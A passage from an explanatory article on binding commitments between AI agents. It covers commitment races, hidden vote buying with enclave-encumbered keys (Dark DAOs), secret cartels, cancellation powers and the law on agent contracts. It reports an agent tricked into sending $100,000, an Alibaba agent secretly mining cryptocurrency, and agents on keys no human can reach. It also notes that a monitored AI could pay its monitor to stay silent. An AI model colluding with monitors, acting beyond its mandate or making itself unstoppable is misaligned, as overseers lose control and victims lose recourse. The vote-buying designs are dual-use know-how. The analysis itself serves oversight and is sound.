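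The two sides still have to propose the same replacement, which could restart the argument about fairness. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player is always willing to accept at least a modest fallback. This fallback gives each player the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example and 2 in the weather split. The partner of an agent that accepts it gets no more than if the agent had conceded completely, so being willing to accept it shouldn't encourage the partner to be stubborn.

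The result assumes that players can read each other's code exactly and that they choose their programs independently. It also assumes that players are certain nobody will treat a renegotiating program more harshly than the stubborn program inside it.

The weather split shows why the original demands must stay the same. Suppose the agents agree that if both stand firm, they will take 2 each and give up the remaining 2. Standing firm is then never worse than yielding. Against a firm partner, an agent gets 2 either way, and against a partner that yields, it gets 4 by standing firm and 3 by yielding. If both agents respond by always standing firm, each gets 2, which is less than the 2⅔ they averaged without the agreement. If they still stand firm only one time in three, the agreement raises their average to about 2.9.

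The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join only if their partner's demands are the same as they would have been without renegotiation. An agent would have to verify what its partner would have demanded in a situation that never arose, and a smart contract can't observe that. The organisation also says that one of the algorithms by DiGiovanni and colleagues needs reworking, because its fallback lacks this condition and so invites exploitation.

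### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to verify that an agent treats a harmless clash as if it were war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) avoids this problem by using promises that others can check after the game. For example, players can promise not to take certain actions, which the paper calls disarmament. A deposit could back such a promise.

Players can also use a token game, in which they write down moves and reveal them at the same time. These moves have no effect by themselves, but the players have bound themselves to act in the real game according to the result.

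Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on a more dangerous version of Chicken, in which the second player has an extra action that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never normally choose it. But 8 is more than the players can earn together in any other way, so they agree to use this action and share the 8.

| Token moves | Original payoffs | What the players do | New payoffs |
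|---|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | Collide 5 times in 12, otherwise both yield | −2, −2 |
| Only the first stands firm | 5, 1 | Take 8 and 0, and the first pays the second 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second stands firm | 1, 5 | Take 8 and 0, and the first pays the second 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | Take 8 and 0, and the first pays the second 4 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to stand firm or yield as before. Those reasons stay the same only if the players still collide some of the time.

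This method can't improve the weather split, even if the agents can pay each other. In three of its four outcomes, the agents already share the full 6, so neither can gain without the other losing. The payoffs of 4 and 2 must therefore stay the same, and any rescaling that keeps them both fixed also keeps the 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this limit by having an outsider buy a contract that pays out according to the result of the token game. They show that this works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. They also tested their methods on randomly generated games, using calculations rather than AI agents, and found that payments between players made improvements much more common and larger.

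### Would a clever agent ignore a hasty commitment?

Sceptics argue that sophisticated agents wouldn't reward anyone for committing first. Suppose B yields slightly less than three times in four when A binds itself to stand firm. A then averages just under 3, which is no better than an equal split. If A expects this, it has no reason to bind itself.

This policy also keeps small disagreements from becoming disasters like the war between Kokotajlo's two AI systems. If A could demand any share and sincerely thought that 3.2 was fair, B would need to refuse only slightly more than one time in sixteen to leave A worse off on average than if it had asked for 3.

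But the policy only deters an agent that expects it. If A has already bound itself, perhaps because it thought most agents would give in, the two collide about one time in four, and B averages 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get by yielding. A could also bind itself to punish anyone who uses B's policy. The agents would then race to commit to policies for responding to demands, instead of to the demands themselves.

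The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued in April 2025 that an agent can resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Ignoring the other side protects an agent from pressure, but if both agents do it, neither can take the other's commitment into account, and they can end up with commitments that conflict.

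DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. That seems reasonable, since sceptics of a commitment race have shown that an agent can make hasty commitments unprofitable, but not that agents from different developers will all choose to do so or will agree on what is fair.

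### Has anyone observed a race?

None of these works reports a commitment race between AI agents, in an experiment or in practical use. The evidence consists of arguments and mathematical models. The agents trained by Stastny and colleagues sometimes failed to agree on a norm, but they weren't competing to bind themselves first. Trading bots compete for the earliest place in a block, but they do it to trade ahead of others rather than to commit first.

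The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It intends to start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations in which agents delegate to other agents. Its researchers report anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

The organisation expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against other dangers, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no human available to approve the change.

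## Can sealed hardware hide bribery, vote buying and collusion?

Threats and commitment races mostly hurt the agents involved, but bribery and collusion can benefit everyone in the deal while harming outsiders. Distrust between the parties helps protect those outsiders, so a tool that makes promises credible can remove that protection.

### Why corrupt bargains usually fall apart

Suppose a buyer offers a voter 3 to vote yes in a secret ballot. If the buyer pays first, the voter can keep the 3 and vote no, and if the voter votes first, the buyer can keep the money. The same problem stalled the weather sale, but here neither side can go to court, and either can report the other to the police.

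Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives three reasons vote markets normally fail. Vote buying is usually a crime, secret ballots hide how people voted, and voters have no guarantee of payment.

Votes on a blockchain often lack these obstacles. Many take place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that manage shared money through smart contracts and vote on how to use it. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) reports that DAOs held over $17 billion in November 2023. Most give members votes in proportion to their tokens, and anyone can usually see who voted for what.

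A buyer can use an ordinary smart contract to pay for votes. Hacking Distributed published a working example for CarbonVote, a system that polled holders of Ethereum's currency. The contract holds the voters' money until the poll closes, votes yes with all of it, and then returns it with a payment. Neither side can cheat, but the contract is public, so other holders can see how many votes it has bought and discount the result or try to block the contract.

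### Selling a vote from inside an enclave

The same post proposed hiding the purchase with what it called a Dark DAO. The voter keeps their tokens in a wallet whose secret key stays inside a trusted execution environment (an enclave). The enclave's rules let the voter use the key for everything except one vote. The buyer controls that vote, and the enclave makes sure the voter gets paid. Attestation lets both sides check the rules before they agree.

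This is key encumbrance, the same technique that let the weather buyer prove it would pay. Austgen and colleagues list three properties that a Dark DAO needs:

- The voter gets paid if and only if the buyer gets the vote.
- The buyer gets nothing else, so it can't spend the voter's tokens.
- Outsiders can't distinguish a sold vote from any other.

A Dark DAO could quietly collect votes until it had enough to win, and refund everyone if it never got enough. Hacking Distributed notes that even the DAO's creator might not know how many people had joined.

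The secrecy can do damage even if few people sell their votes. Members who suspect a Dark DAO may stop trusting the result, and its operator could encourage this distrust by proving that it controls, say, a tenth of the tokens. An operator that expected to lose could also buy some votes for the other side and then reveal the purchase to discredit the winner.

### What a vote costs

Votes can be very cheap compared with the harm that buying them causes. Suppose 1,000 voters would each lose 10 if a proposal passed, and each has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote. Selling a vote then costs its owner 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 on average. A buyer can get the 501 votes it needs for about 50, although the voters will lose 10,000 in total. Buying the votes would be worthwhile even if the buyer gained only 60 from the proposal.

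The price is low because each seller ignores the effect on everyone else. A sale costs the seller 0.10 on average and the other 999 voters a combined 99.90. People who never vote may sell for even less, because they weren't going to use their vote.

The 1% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If each of the other voters were equally likely to vote yes or no, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote would be about 2.5%, and 501 votes would cost about 126.

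A single holder of 501 votes who stood to lose 10 on each would ask for far more, at least 5,010, because they would decide the outcome alone. Austgen and colleagues conclude that spreading votes among more people makes a given number of them cheaper to buy. The buyer also has to deal with more sellers, but a Dark DAO removes that difficulty.

Delegation, in which members let someone else vote for them, doesn't necessarily raise the price. Suppose the 1,000 voters appoint ten delegates with 100 votes each, and each delegate would personally lose 10 if the buyer wins. If the other delegates are equally likely to vote either way, each has about a 25% chance of deciding the result and would sell for about 2.50. The buyer needs six of them, for a total of about 15. Delegates vote in public under a name they may want to protect, so they might charge more, but keeping the sale secret reduces the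 risk to their reputation.

| Who holds the votes | Approximate cost of a majority |
|---|---|
| 1,000 voters, each with a 1% chance of deciding | 50 |
| 1,000 voters in an evenly balanced vote | 126 |
| Ten delegates in an evenly balanced vote | 15 |
| One holder with 501 votes | 5,010 |

A conditional promise can reduce the price further. Austgen and colleagues describe a "pivotal" bribe. In the example, the buyer would promise every voter 0.01 for voting yes, or 10.01 if that vote decides the result. A voter is always 0.01 better off voting yes than voting no, because the larger payment covers the loss of 10. If everyone accepts, the proposal wins by 1,000 votes to none, so no single vote decides the result and the buyer pays only 10 in total.

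The buyer must be able to keep the promise in the worst case. If exactly 501 people voted yes, each of their votes would be decisive, and the buyer would owe about 5,015. It could lock that amount in escrow and expect to get nearly all of it back. Without a believable deposit, voters would have little reason to accept. The calculation assumes that voters care only about money, but some would refuse to sell their vote for a cent.

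The same arithmetic applies to UMA, which settles disputes by token vote. Its penalty for voting against the majority doesn't deter people from selling their votes if they expect the buyer to win.

### Why secret ballots and identity checks fail

Hiding the votes doesn't stop vote buying if the voter's key is in an enclave that will sign only the buyer's choice. A buyer would normally need to see the ballot to check what it paid for, but here it knows which program will cast the vote. Some electronic voting systems also let a voter who has sold or been forced into a vote change it later in secret. Hacking Distributed points out that these systems assume that voters control their own keys, and a voter whose key is locked in the enclave can't secretly vote again.

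Giving each person exactly one vote doesn't solve the problem. An identity system can check that each key belongs to a different person, but not that its owner decides how to use it. Hacking Distributed describes a hypothetical buyer who pays people a smaller sum up front in exchange for their basic income, or rents the identity of someone with good credit.

Encumbered keys can undermine quadratic voting, which is meant to limit the power of the rich. Under this system, a person's voting weight is the square root of the number of tokens they hold, so someone with 256 tokens has a weight of 16. Austgen and colleagues consider what happens if that person keeps 4 tokens and lends 4 to each of 63 other people. Each of the 64 accounts then has a weight of 2, for a total of 128, eight times as much. Normally the borrowers could keep the tokens or vote as they liked, but encumbered keys make them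 return the tokens and vote as the lender wants.

*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from votes to anything that a key controls. Blockchain systems generally assume that one person or organisation controls each key. The paper's wallet platform, also called Liquefaction, breaks this assumption by letting several people hold different rights over one key, without leaving direct traces on the blockchain. Its users could share or rent out assets that are supposed to stay with one owner, such as non-transferable tokens.

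An AI agent's owner could likewise rent out the key that controls the agent's registered identity, letting a stranger benefit from the agent's good record.

Key encumbrance has honest uses too. A group could raise money for an auction without showing rivals how much it can bid. Austgen and colleagues mention ConstitutionDAO, which lost an auction apparently in part because it had raised its money in public. A rule against all encumbered keys would prevent such cooperation as well as bribery.

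### What people have built and what they have used

In 2018, the Dark DAO was only a design. Hacking Distributed described the need for an Intel licence as the design's main practical drawback, since Intel was unlikely to approve malicious software.

Five years later, Austgen and colleagues built what they call the first working prototype. It ran on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose computers use Intel's enclaves. It could buy votes on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs hold their polls. Sapphire already managed the enclaves, so the researchers could write the Dark DAO as a smart contract. At October 2023 prices, setting up an account and selling one vote cost about a third of a cent in transaction fees.

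They also built a simpler version for people who don't want to manage an encumbered wallet. It turns a DAO's tokens into new ones that anyone can trade. The new tokens carry a share of the bribes but no vote, and the system auctions the votes automatically. This version hides less, because people who convert their tokens back can discover some of the accounts involved.

The prototypes show the idea can work, but the security analysis assumes the enclaves are secure and excludes side channels. Hardware attacks published since then make that assumption less safe. An attacker who extracted the keys could cheat the buyer or expose the sellers.

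Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat in 2023. Most DAOs had a few very large holders, so a briber could approach those holders directly instead of recruiting hundreds of strangers. They expected the danger to grow if voting power became more widely spread.

Neither their work nor the original post reports a Dark DAO in use. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that none has been used than it would be for most crimes, because a successful Dark DAO would be designed to leave no visible trace.

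Open vote buying, by contrast, is already a business. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* names LobbyFi and Event Horizon among the major platforms that facilitate it. The paper also considers cases in which buyers had altruistic aims, so buyers are not always trying to loot a treasury. An open market lets opponents see that votes are for sale and respond. These platforms show that some people will trade votes, but they are not evidence that anyone is doing so through enclaves.

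### Cartels that don't need trust

A cartel faces the same problem as a vote buyer, because each member gains by cheating the others. Suppose two sellers offer a buyer the same weather data, which costs 1 to supply and is worth 5 to the buyer. Competition pushes the price towards 1, so the buyer gains almost 4.

If the sellers agree to charge just under 5 and each has an even chance of making the sale, each earns almost 2 on average. But either could cut its price slightly, win the sale for certain and earn almost 4, so the agreement tends to collapse. If each seller locks up a deposit of 2 that it loses if it undercuts the other, neither gains by cheating, and the buyer's gain falls to almost nothing. A second buyer who values the data at 3 would stop buying, and the gain of 2 from that sale would be lost.

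The sellers' contract works the same way as the pledge to share research, but its effect on outsiders is different. In the story that gives the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the players are two suspects who cooperate with each other by not confessing. The experiments with language models measured cooperation by the players' own payoffs, in games with nobody else to harm, so they can't show whether better contracts would help or hurt the public.

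A public contract is a poor place to hide a cartel because investigators can read it. An enclave could keep the pricing rule and the member list secret. Outsiders would then see only similar prices, which can also result from honest competition. The enclave would still need reliable reports of each member's sales, because a member could offer secret discounts outside the system.

Some cartels could profit from the vote itself, without anyone paying a bribe. Austgen and colleagues describe a group that bets on a token losing value, votes for a decision that lowers its price, and shares the profit. The group has to keep the plan secret, because other traders who knew about it would sell first and reduce the profit. An enclave could signal members when to bet without letting them prove to outsiders that the signal was real.

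The same concern applies when one AI system monitors another, because the monitor offers less protection if the system it watches can reliably reward it for staying silent.

### Proving that a person knows the whole key

An encumbered key works only if its nominal owner never gets hold of it. Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues used this to design a defence called a proof of complete knowledge, which Austgen and colleagues recommend. Before accepting a vote, a DAO would ask for proof that the whole key has been, or could have been, visible outside any enclave. For example, a secure chip in the voter's phone might certify that it had revealed the key to the phone's ordinary software. A Dark DAO couldn't allow this, because the voter could then use the key to vote differently.

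This defence depends on trusted hardware too, so someone who can forge a chip's certificate can also forge the proof. Checking phones' signatures on Ethereum was still expensive in 2023. A voter who knows the whole key can still sell their vote through an open contract or give the key to the buyer, although the buyer then has to trust the voter not to use a copy.

The proof also conflicts with honest commitments. The weather buyer's agent can make a binding promise to pay only because its owner doesn't know the key. A platform that required the proof from every account would exclude that agent. DAOs could reasonably require the proof for votes and let agents use encumbered keys for payments, but an account that both votes and pays would have to separate the two.

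### Changing the vote

Voting rules can make bribery less rewarding or less reliable. A DAO could create voters' keys under supervision, or let people replace a rented key by appearing in person. Both methods require someone the members trust, and many DAOs exist to avoid that.

Ballots that voters can sign in advance might also help. A voter could sign a no vote before putting their key in the enclave, take the bribe, and submit the no vote afterwards. This makes the buyer less certain of getting the vote they paid for. It works only if the voter controlled the key beforehand and can predict the exact ballot. On Snapshot, each ballot includes details of the proposal that are hard to guess before the proposal appears.

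The voters could use a commitment device themselves. If each locked a deposit of 10 that they would forfeit by voting yes, buying 501 yes votes would cost a briber about 5,060 instead of 50. But everyone would have to agree on the right vote beforehand, and a rich member could use the same contract to pressure others into voting no.

Hacking Distributed recommends treating votes on a blockchain as signals rather than final decisions. Members should also be able to leave for a copy of the system that rejects the result. Leaving limits what a vote buyer can take, especially if decisions take effect only after a delay. But the delay also slows honest decisions, and members who leave may not be able to take their share of a common treasury.

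### Detection and the law

An investigator could pose as a buyer to find out who is selling votes. According to Austgen and colleagues, this would reveal the accounts behind the votes the investigator bought, but the sellers could move their tokens to new accounts. Paying for votes might also attract more sellers. Published offers show the most a buyer is prepared to spend but not how many people have accepted.

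Still, someone who needs votes from 501 strangers has to tell a lot of people about the offer, so it's hard to hide that a scheme exists, even if its size stays secret. A cartel of two sellers is easier to hide because it doesn't have to advertise.

Vote buying is a federal crime in the United States, but laws about public elections may not apply to a DAO. Prosecutors also have to identify the people behind the accounts, who may live in different countries. Prosecutors may do better by looking for whoever benefited from the decision, because the buyer eventually has to collect its profit.

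The law can also encourage people to inform on each other. Competition authorities often offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses, which gives each member a reason to betray the rest. A cartel could require a deposit that members forfeit if they talk, but an enclave can't observe a private conversation with the police. Informing is therefore harder to prevent than cheating on a vote or a payment. But an informer may have little to offer if the enclave has hidden the other members' identities.

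## Who should be able to cancel a binding commitment, and who is liable for it?

The public would benefit if someone could cancel a cartel's contract. Honest agents may also need to cancel contracts, because an agent can bind its principal by mistake. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000.

A rule that let the owner recall that payment would also let a dishonest owner recall a payment after receiving the goods. Any power to cancel therefore makes a promise less reliable, but without one, people may be held to an error.

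### What a power to cancel does to a deposit

A deposit *d* deters cheating if *q* × *d* is more than the gain *g*. Now suppose that a principal that has broken its promise can withdraw the deposit with probability *w* before it is forfeited. Only the share 1 − *w* still deters, so the rule becomes

*q* × (1 − *w*) × *d* > *g*.

In the pooled research example, *g* is 1. If the judge catches every breach, the deposit must be more than 1 when *w* is zero, more than 2 when *w* is one half, and more than 10 when *w* is 0.9. The research pledge uses deposits of 1.5, which are large enough only if *w* is below one third.

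A larger deposit can make up for a moderate *w*, but is unreliable when *w* is close to 1. If a partner estimates *w* at 0.9 and asks for a deposit slightly above 10, but *w* is really 0.99, a cheat's expected loss is only about 0.1.

Since *w* is the chance of escaping after a breach, a power to cancel does little damage if parties can use it to correct errors but rarely to get away with cheating. The common designs differ mainly in how well they distinguish errors from cheating.

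### Comparing the designs

An expiry date limits how long an error lasts. Suppose a seller promises daily weather readings for 3 each, and the cost of producing each one then rises from 1 to 5. The seller loses 2 a day, which adds up to 730 if the commitment lasts a year but only 60 if it expires after 30 days. However, the shorter commitment leaves the buyer with no protection after day 30. If the buyer has built a product around the readings by then, the seller can demand a much higher price.

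A cap limits the amount at risk. The weather buyer put 30 into its enclave's account, so the enclave can't lose more than 30, however badly its model judges the files. The seller can see the balance, so a promise to pay up to 30 is as credible as it would be without the cap, but the buyer can't credibly promise to pay 50. The cap has to cover total spending, because a faulty agent could get around a limit on single payments by making many small ones.

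Delayed execution gives people time to notice an error. If the contract held each payment for 24 hours and let the buyer cancel it, a careful seller would wait a day before sending the file, and a forecast for tomorrow would be useless by then. The buyer would also get a free option, like the first party in the token swap. Delaying withdrawals of the deposit is safer for the seller. A principal that must give a week's notice before taking back its deposit can't escape a penalty for a breach that the judge confirms within that week.

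Cancellation by mutual consent barely weakens a promise's credibility, because the partner relying on the promise has to agree. It suits cases like the flood at the weather station, where both sides might accept readings from another source. But a partner that profits from an error can refuse. If the buyer's agent agreed to pay 30 when it meant 3, the seller would lose 27 by cancelling. Mutual consent also doesn't protect outsiders from contracts such as a cartel's, which the members want to continue.

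Several people can share an emergency stop so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose each holder independently has a 0.1 probability of helping a cheating principal and a 0.8 probability of responding in time to a real emergency. The last column uses the research example and assumes that the judge catches every breach.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a cheat gets the stop (*w*) | Chance that the stop works in an emergency | Deposit must exceed |
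|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 10% | 80% | 1.11 |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.97% | 1.69 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% | 1.01 |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 33% | 1.00 |

Requiring three signatures out of five is better in both respects than having a single holder, provided the holders are independent. If all five work for the principal, *w* could be close to 1 however many signatures are required.

An upgradeable contract lets someone replace its code to fix bugs or handle situations that nobody foresaw. It is also the most dangerous design for the partner, because whoever can replace the code can remove every other protection. Advance notice lets partners leave before a change, but it doesn't help a seller that has already sent its file. The contract could apply new code only to new deals, but any bugs would then remain in the old ones.

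### Why Marino and Juels want more ways to stop agents

Banks can freeze accounts and reverse many payments, but blockchains usually allow neither. Marino and Juels argue that this creates new kinds of harm when AI agents use blockchains. They call the first "autonomy", because people may be unable to stop or undo an agent's transactions. The second, "anonymity", makes it hard to trace a harmful account to an agent. The third, "automaticity", means that strangers will work for an agent they don't trust, because a smart contract guarantees their pay.

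In the pyramid-scheme scenario, the agent bets the proceeds on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that pays for their murder. The contract could still attract killers after someone shut the agent down, so a switch that stops only the agent is not enough.

The real incidents they cite are less extreme. One is Lobstar Wilde's mistake. In another, an attacker tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending $100,000 in cryptocurrency. In a third, researchers at Alibaba found that one of their agents had secretly opened network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. None of these cases involved a harmful contract that nobody could stop, so the argument for a new kind of harm still rests mostly on reasoning.

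Marino and Juels acknowledge that critics may see only familiar blockchain crimes committed by a new culprit. They also note that blockchain transactions are less final than people often assume. Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once, and some contracts contain "escape hatches".

They propose testing agents for harmful uses of cryptocurrency before release, even if developers don't intend to give the agents access to it. They also call for research on spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts. To win support from blockchain users, they would apply these controls only to agents. That would be hard to enforce because, as they point out, observers often can't tell whether an account belongs to an agent or a person. An agent might also get around the human signature by persuading people to approve transactions without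 checking them.

### Keys that no human can reach

An agent can also run where its owner can't access its key. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and Oasis, whose blockchain hosted the Dark DAO prototype. The partnership lets developers run agents on a network of trusted execution environments, so switching off one machine would not necessarily stop an agent.

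The main argument for this arrangement is that the owner may be the one who wants to cheat, as in the weather sale. An unreachable key is also harder to steal. Several principals could share an agent that none of them controls, such as a mediator.

However, nobody can correct the agent if it makes a mistake or pursues the wrong goal. Marino and Juels warn that if the agent is also anonymous, it may be impossible to identify or disable, and its victims may have no one to prosecute and no funds to recover.

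The seller dealing with the weather buyer only needs to know that the firm can't take back the 30 before the week is over, so the agent doesn't have to run forever. A fixed spending rule, a small balance and an end date provide this assurance and limit the damage. An emergency stop could block new deals but let the program finish paying for old ones. The case for an unreachable key is much weaker when a language model can spend freely, earn more and pay for its own computers indefinitely.

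### Whose promise is it?

Software can't be sued, so the law must connect an agent's promise to a person or company. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact or adapt. Under the model law, two parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system carried out. Without such an agreement, the action is treated as that of the person who used the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this.

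UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no legal personality. To identify the user, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The forecasting firm would probably be responsible for its buying agent's promises even if another company ran the software. The firm might still have a claim against that company. The Model Law leaves that claim, and what the responsible person owes, to other law.

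This approach could apply to someone who launched an agent and gave up its key, because control is only one of the factors. Traditional agency law fits such cases less well. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) describes it as governing relationships in which one person agrees to let another act but keeps the right to control them. Someone who gives up an agent's key gives up much of that control. Neither approach helps a victim who can't find out who launched the agent.

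Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that an AI agent can probably bind its user to a contract this way.

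English law is similar. The Law Commission's *Smart contracts* summarises its November 2021 advice to the British government that the law of England and Wales could accommodate legally binding smart contracts without new legislation. Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says* reports that a court would interpret a term written in code by asking what it means to a "reasonable coder".

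In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades, the court found that the parties formed a contract when one trading program accepted another's offer. According to JD Supra, it didn't matter that neither party knew whether their programs would trade or at what price. Those programs always gave the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so the case doesn't settle how courts will treat them. The Model Law explicitly covers both kinds of system.

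### Mistakes and illegal terms

The Model Law includes an optional rule on unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that that person didn't expect it.

For example, if the buying agent offered 300 for a file that normally sells for 3, the seller should realise that something had gone wrong. The seller would have no reason to suspect an offer of 4, so the firm would remain bound. The firm loses little credibility under this rule, because an honest seller can still rely on any offer that looks normal.

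A court may reach its decision long after the code has moved the money. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* explains that the Law Commission envisaged courts ordering the parties to deploy new code that reverses or overrides the original. Such an order is more useful for a contract that is still running than for one that has already paid out.

A court can also declare a contract void for common mistake, for example if the code ran in a way that contradicted what both parties believed. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the party that lost out may then be able to recover what it transferred. The recipient would have to pay the money back, but the blockchain record would stay the same.

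Automating an illegal term doesn't make it valid. The Model Law recognizes automated contracts, but UNCITRAL's guide says this recognition doesn't concern whether their content is lawful and leaves in place other grounds for refusing enforcement. A contract might automatically collect the thief's 4 from the forecasting firm, but the thief would have no legal right to keep it.

Programmers therefore cannot remove a court's power to cancel a commitment. This makes commitments between honest partners somewhat less certain, although courts act only on limited grounds and need to find a defendant with money. A thief who hides behind an anonymous account may escape court orders.

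### Proving what the agents agreed

A court or arbitrator needs to know which terms applied, but two agents may leave incomplete or conflicting records. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presented an open standard for this problem in June 2026. The association manages the standard with Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google, IBM and Circle.

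The protocol uses the same kind of hash as a sealed commitment:

1. The seller publishes its terms and their hash. The terms can name the law that applies and how the parties will settle disputes.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, checks that they match the hash, and decides whether to accept them.
3. If the agent accepts, the hash is recorded with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
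4. In a dispute, either side can hash its copy and compare the result with the recorded one.

Neither side can later substitute different terms. But the protocol doesn't hold money, block payments or make an agreement enforceable, as the association acknowledges. It would complement an escrow contract or a payment standard such as AP2, which records what the user authorised.

A draft of the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* describes four levels. At the first, the seller only posts its terms online. The second adds the hash of the terms, the third adds the buyer's digital signature on that hash, and the fourth adds a dispute process, the governing law and contact details. According to the draft, no binding legal authority has settled whether an agent accepts terms on its principal's behalf just by dealing with a seller at the first level. A signature is stronger evidence of consent, though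 someone may still dispute whether the agent had authority to sign.

The association has an interest in encouraging agents to choose arbitration, but better records would help in court as well.

### What consumers can dispute

The Future of Privacy Forum says that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, individuals may undo an automated purchase made in error if they had no chance to prevent or correct the error. A company can't remove this right through its terms of service. Partly for this reason, many shopping agents still ask users to confirm purchases or cap spending, which also protects users from other errors.

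A consumer with the right to undo a purchase may still not get a refund. Card networks can reverse disputed payments, but Tech Times reported in May 2026 that this process doesn't cover stablecoin payments, such as those made through x402. If an agent makes an unauthorised x402 purchase, the consumer has no card company to complain to and may not know whether the seller or the agent's provider is responsible.

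Another US rule, Regulation E, lets consumers dispute mistaken electronic transfers from their accounts. According to Tech Times, giving an agent permission to pay could arguably count as authorising its payments under the rule. The rule doesn't address what happens when the agent then ignores its instructions and buys the wrong thing. Tech Times found that neither the Federal Trade Commission nor any state regulator had proposed rules on who is liable for agents' purchases.

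In Europe, consumer protection law can override terms that a shopper's agent accepted. The European Law Institute, a research body, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). These rules are proposals for legislators and don't by themselves give consumers new rights.
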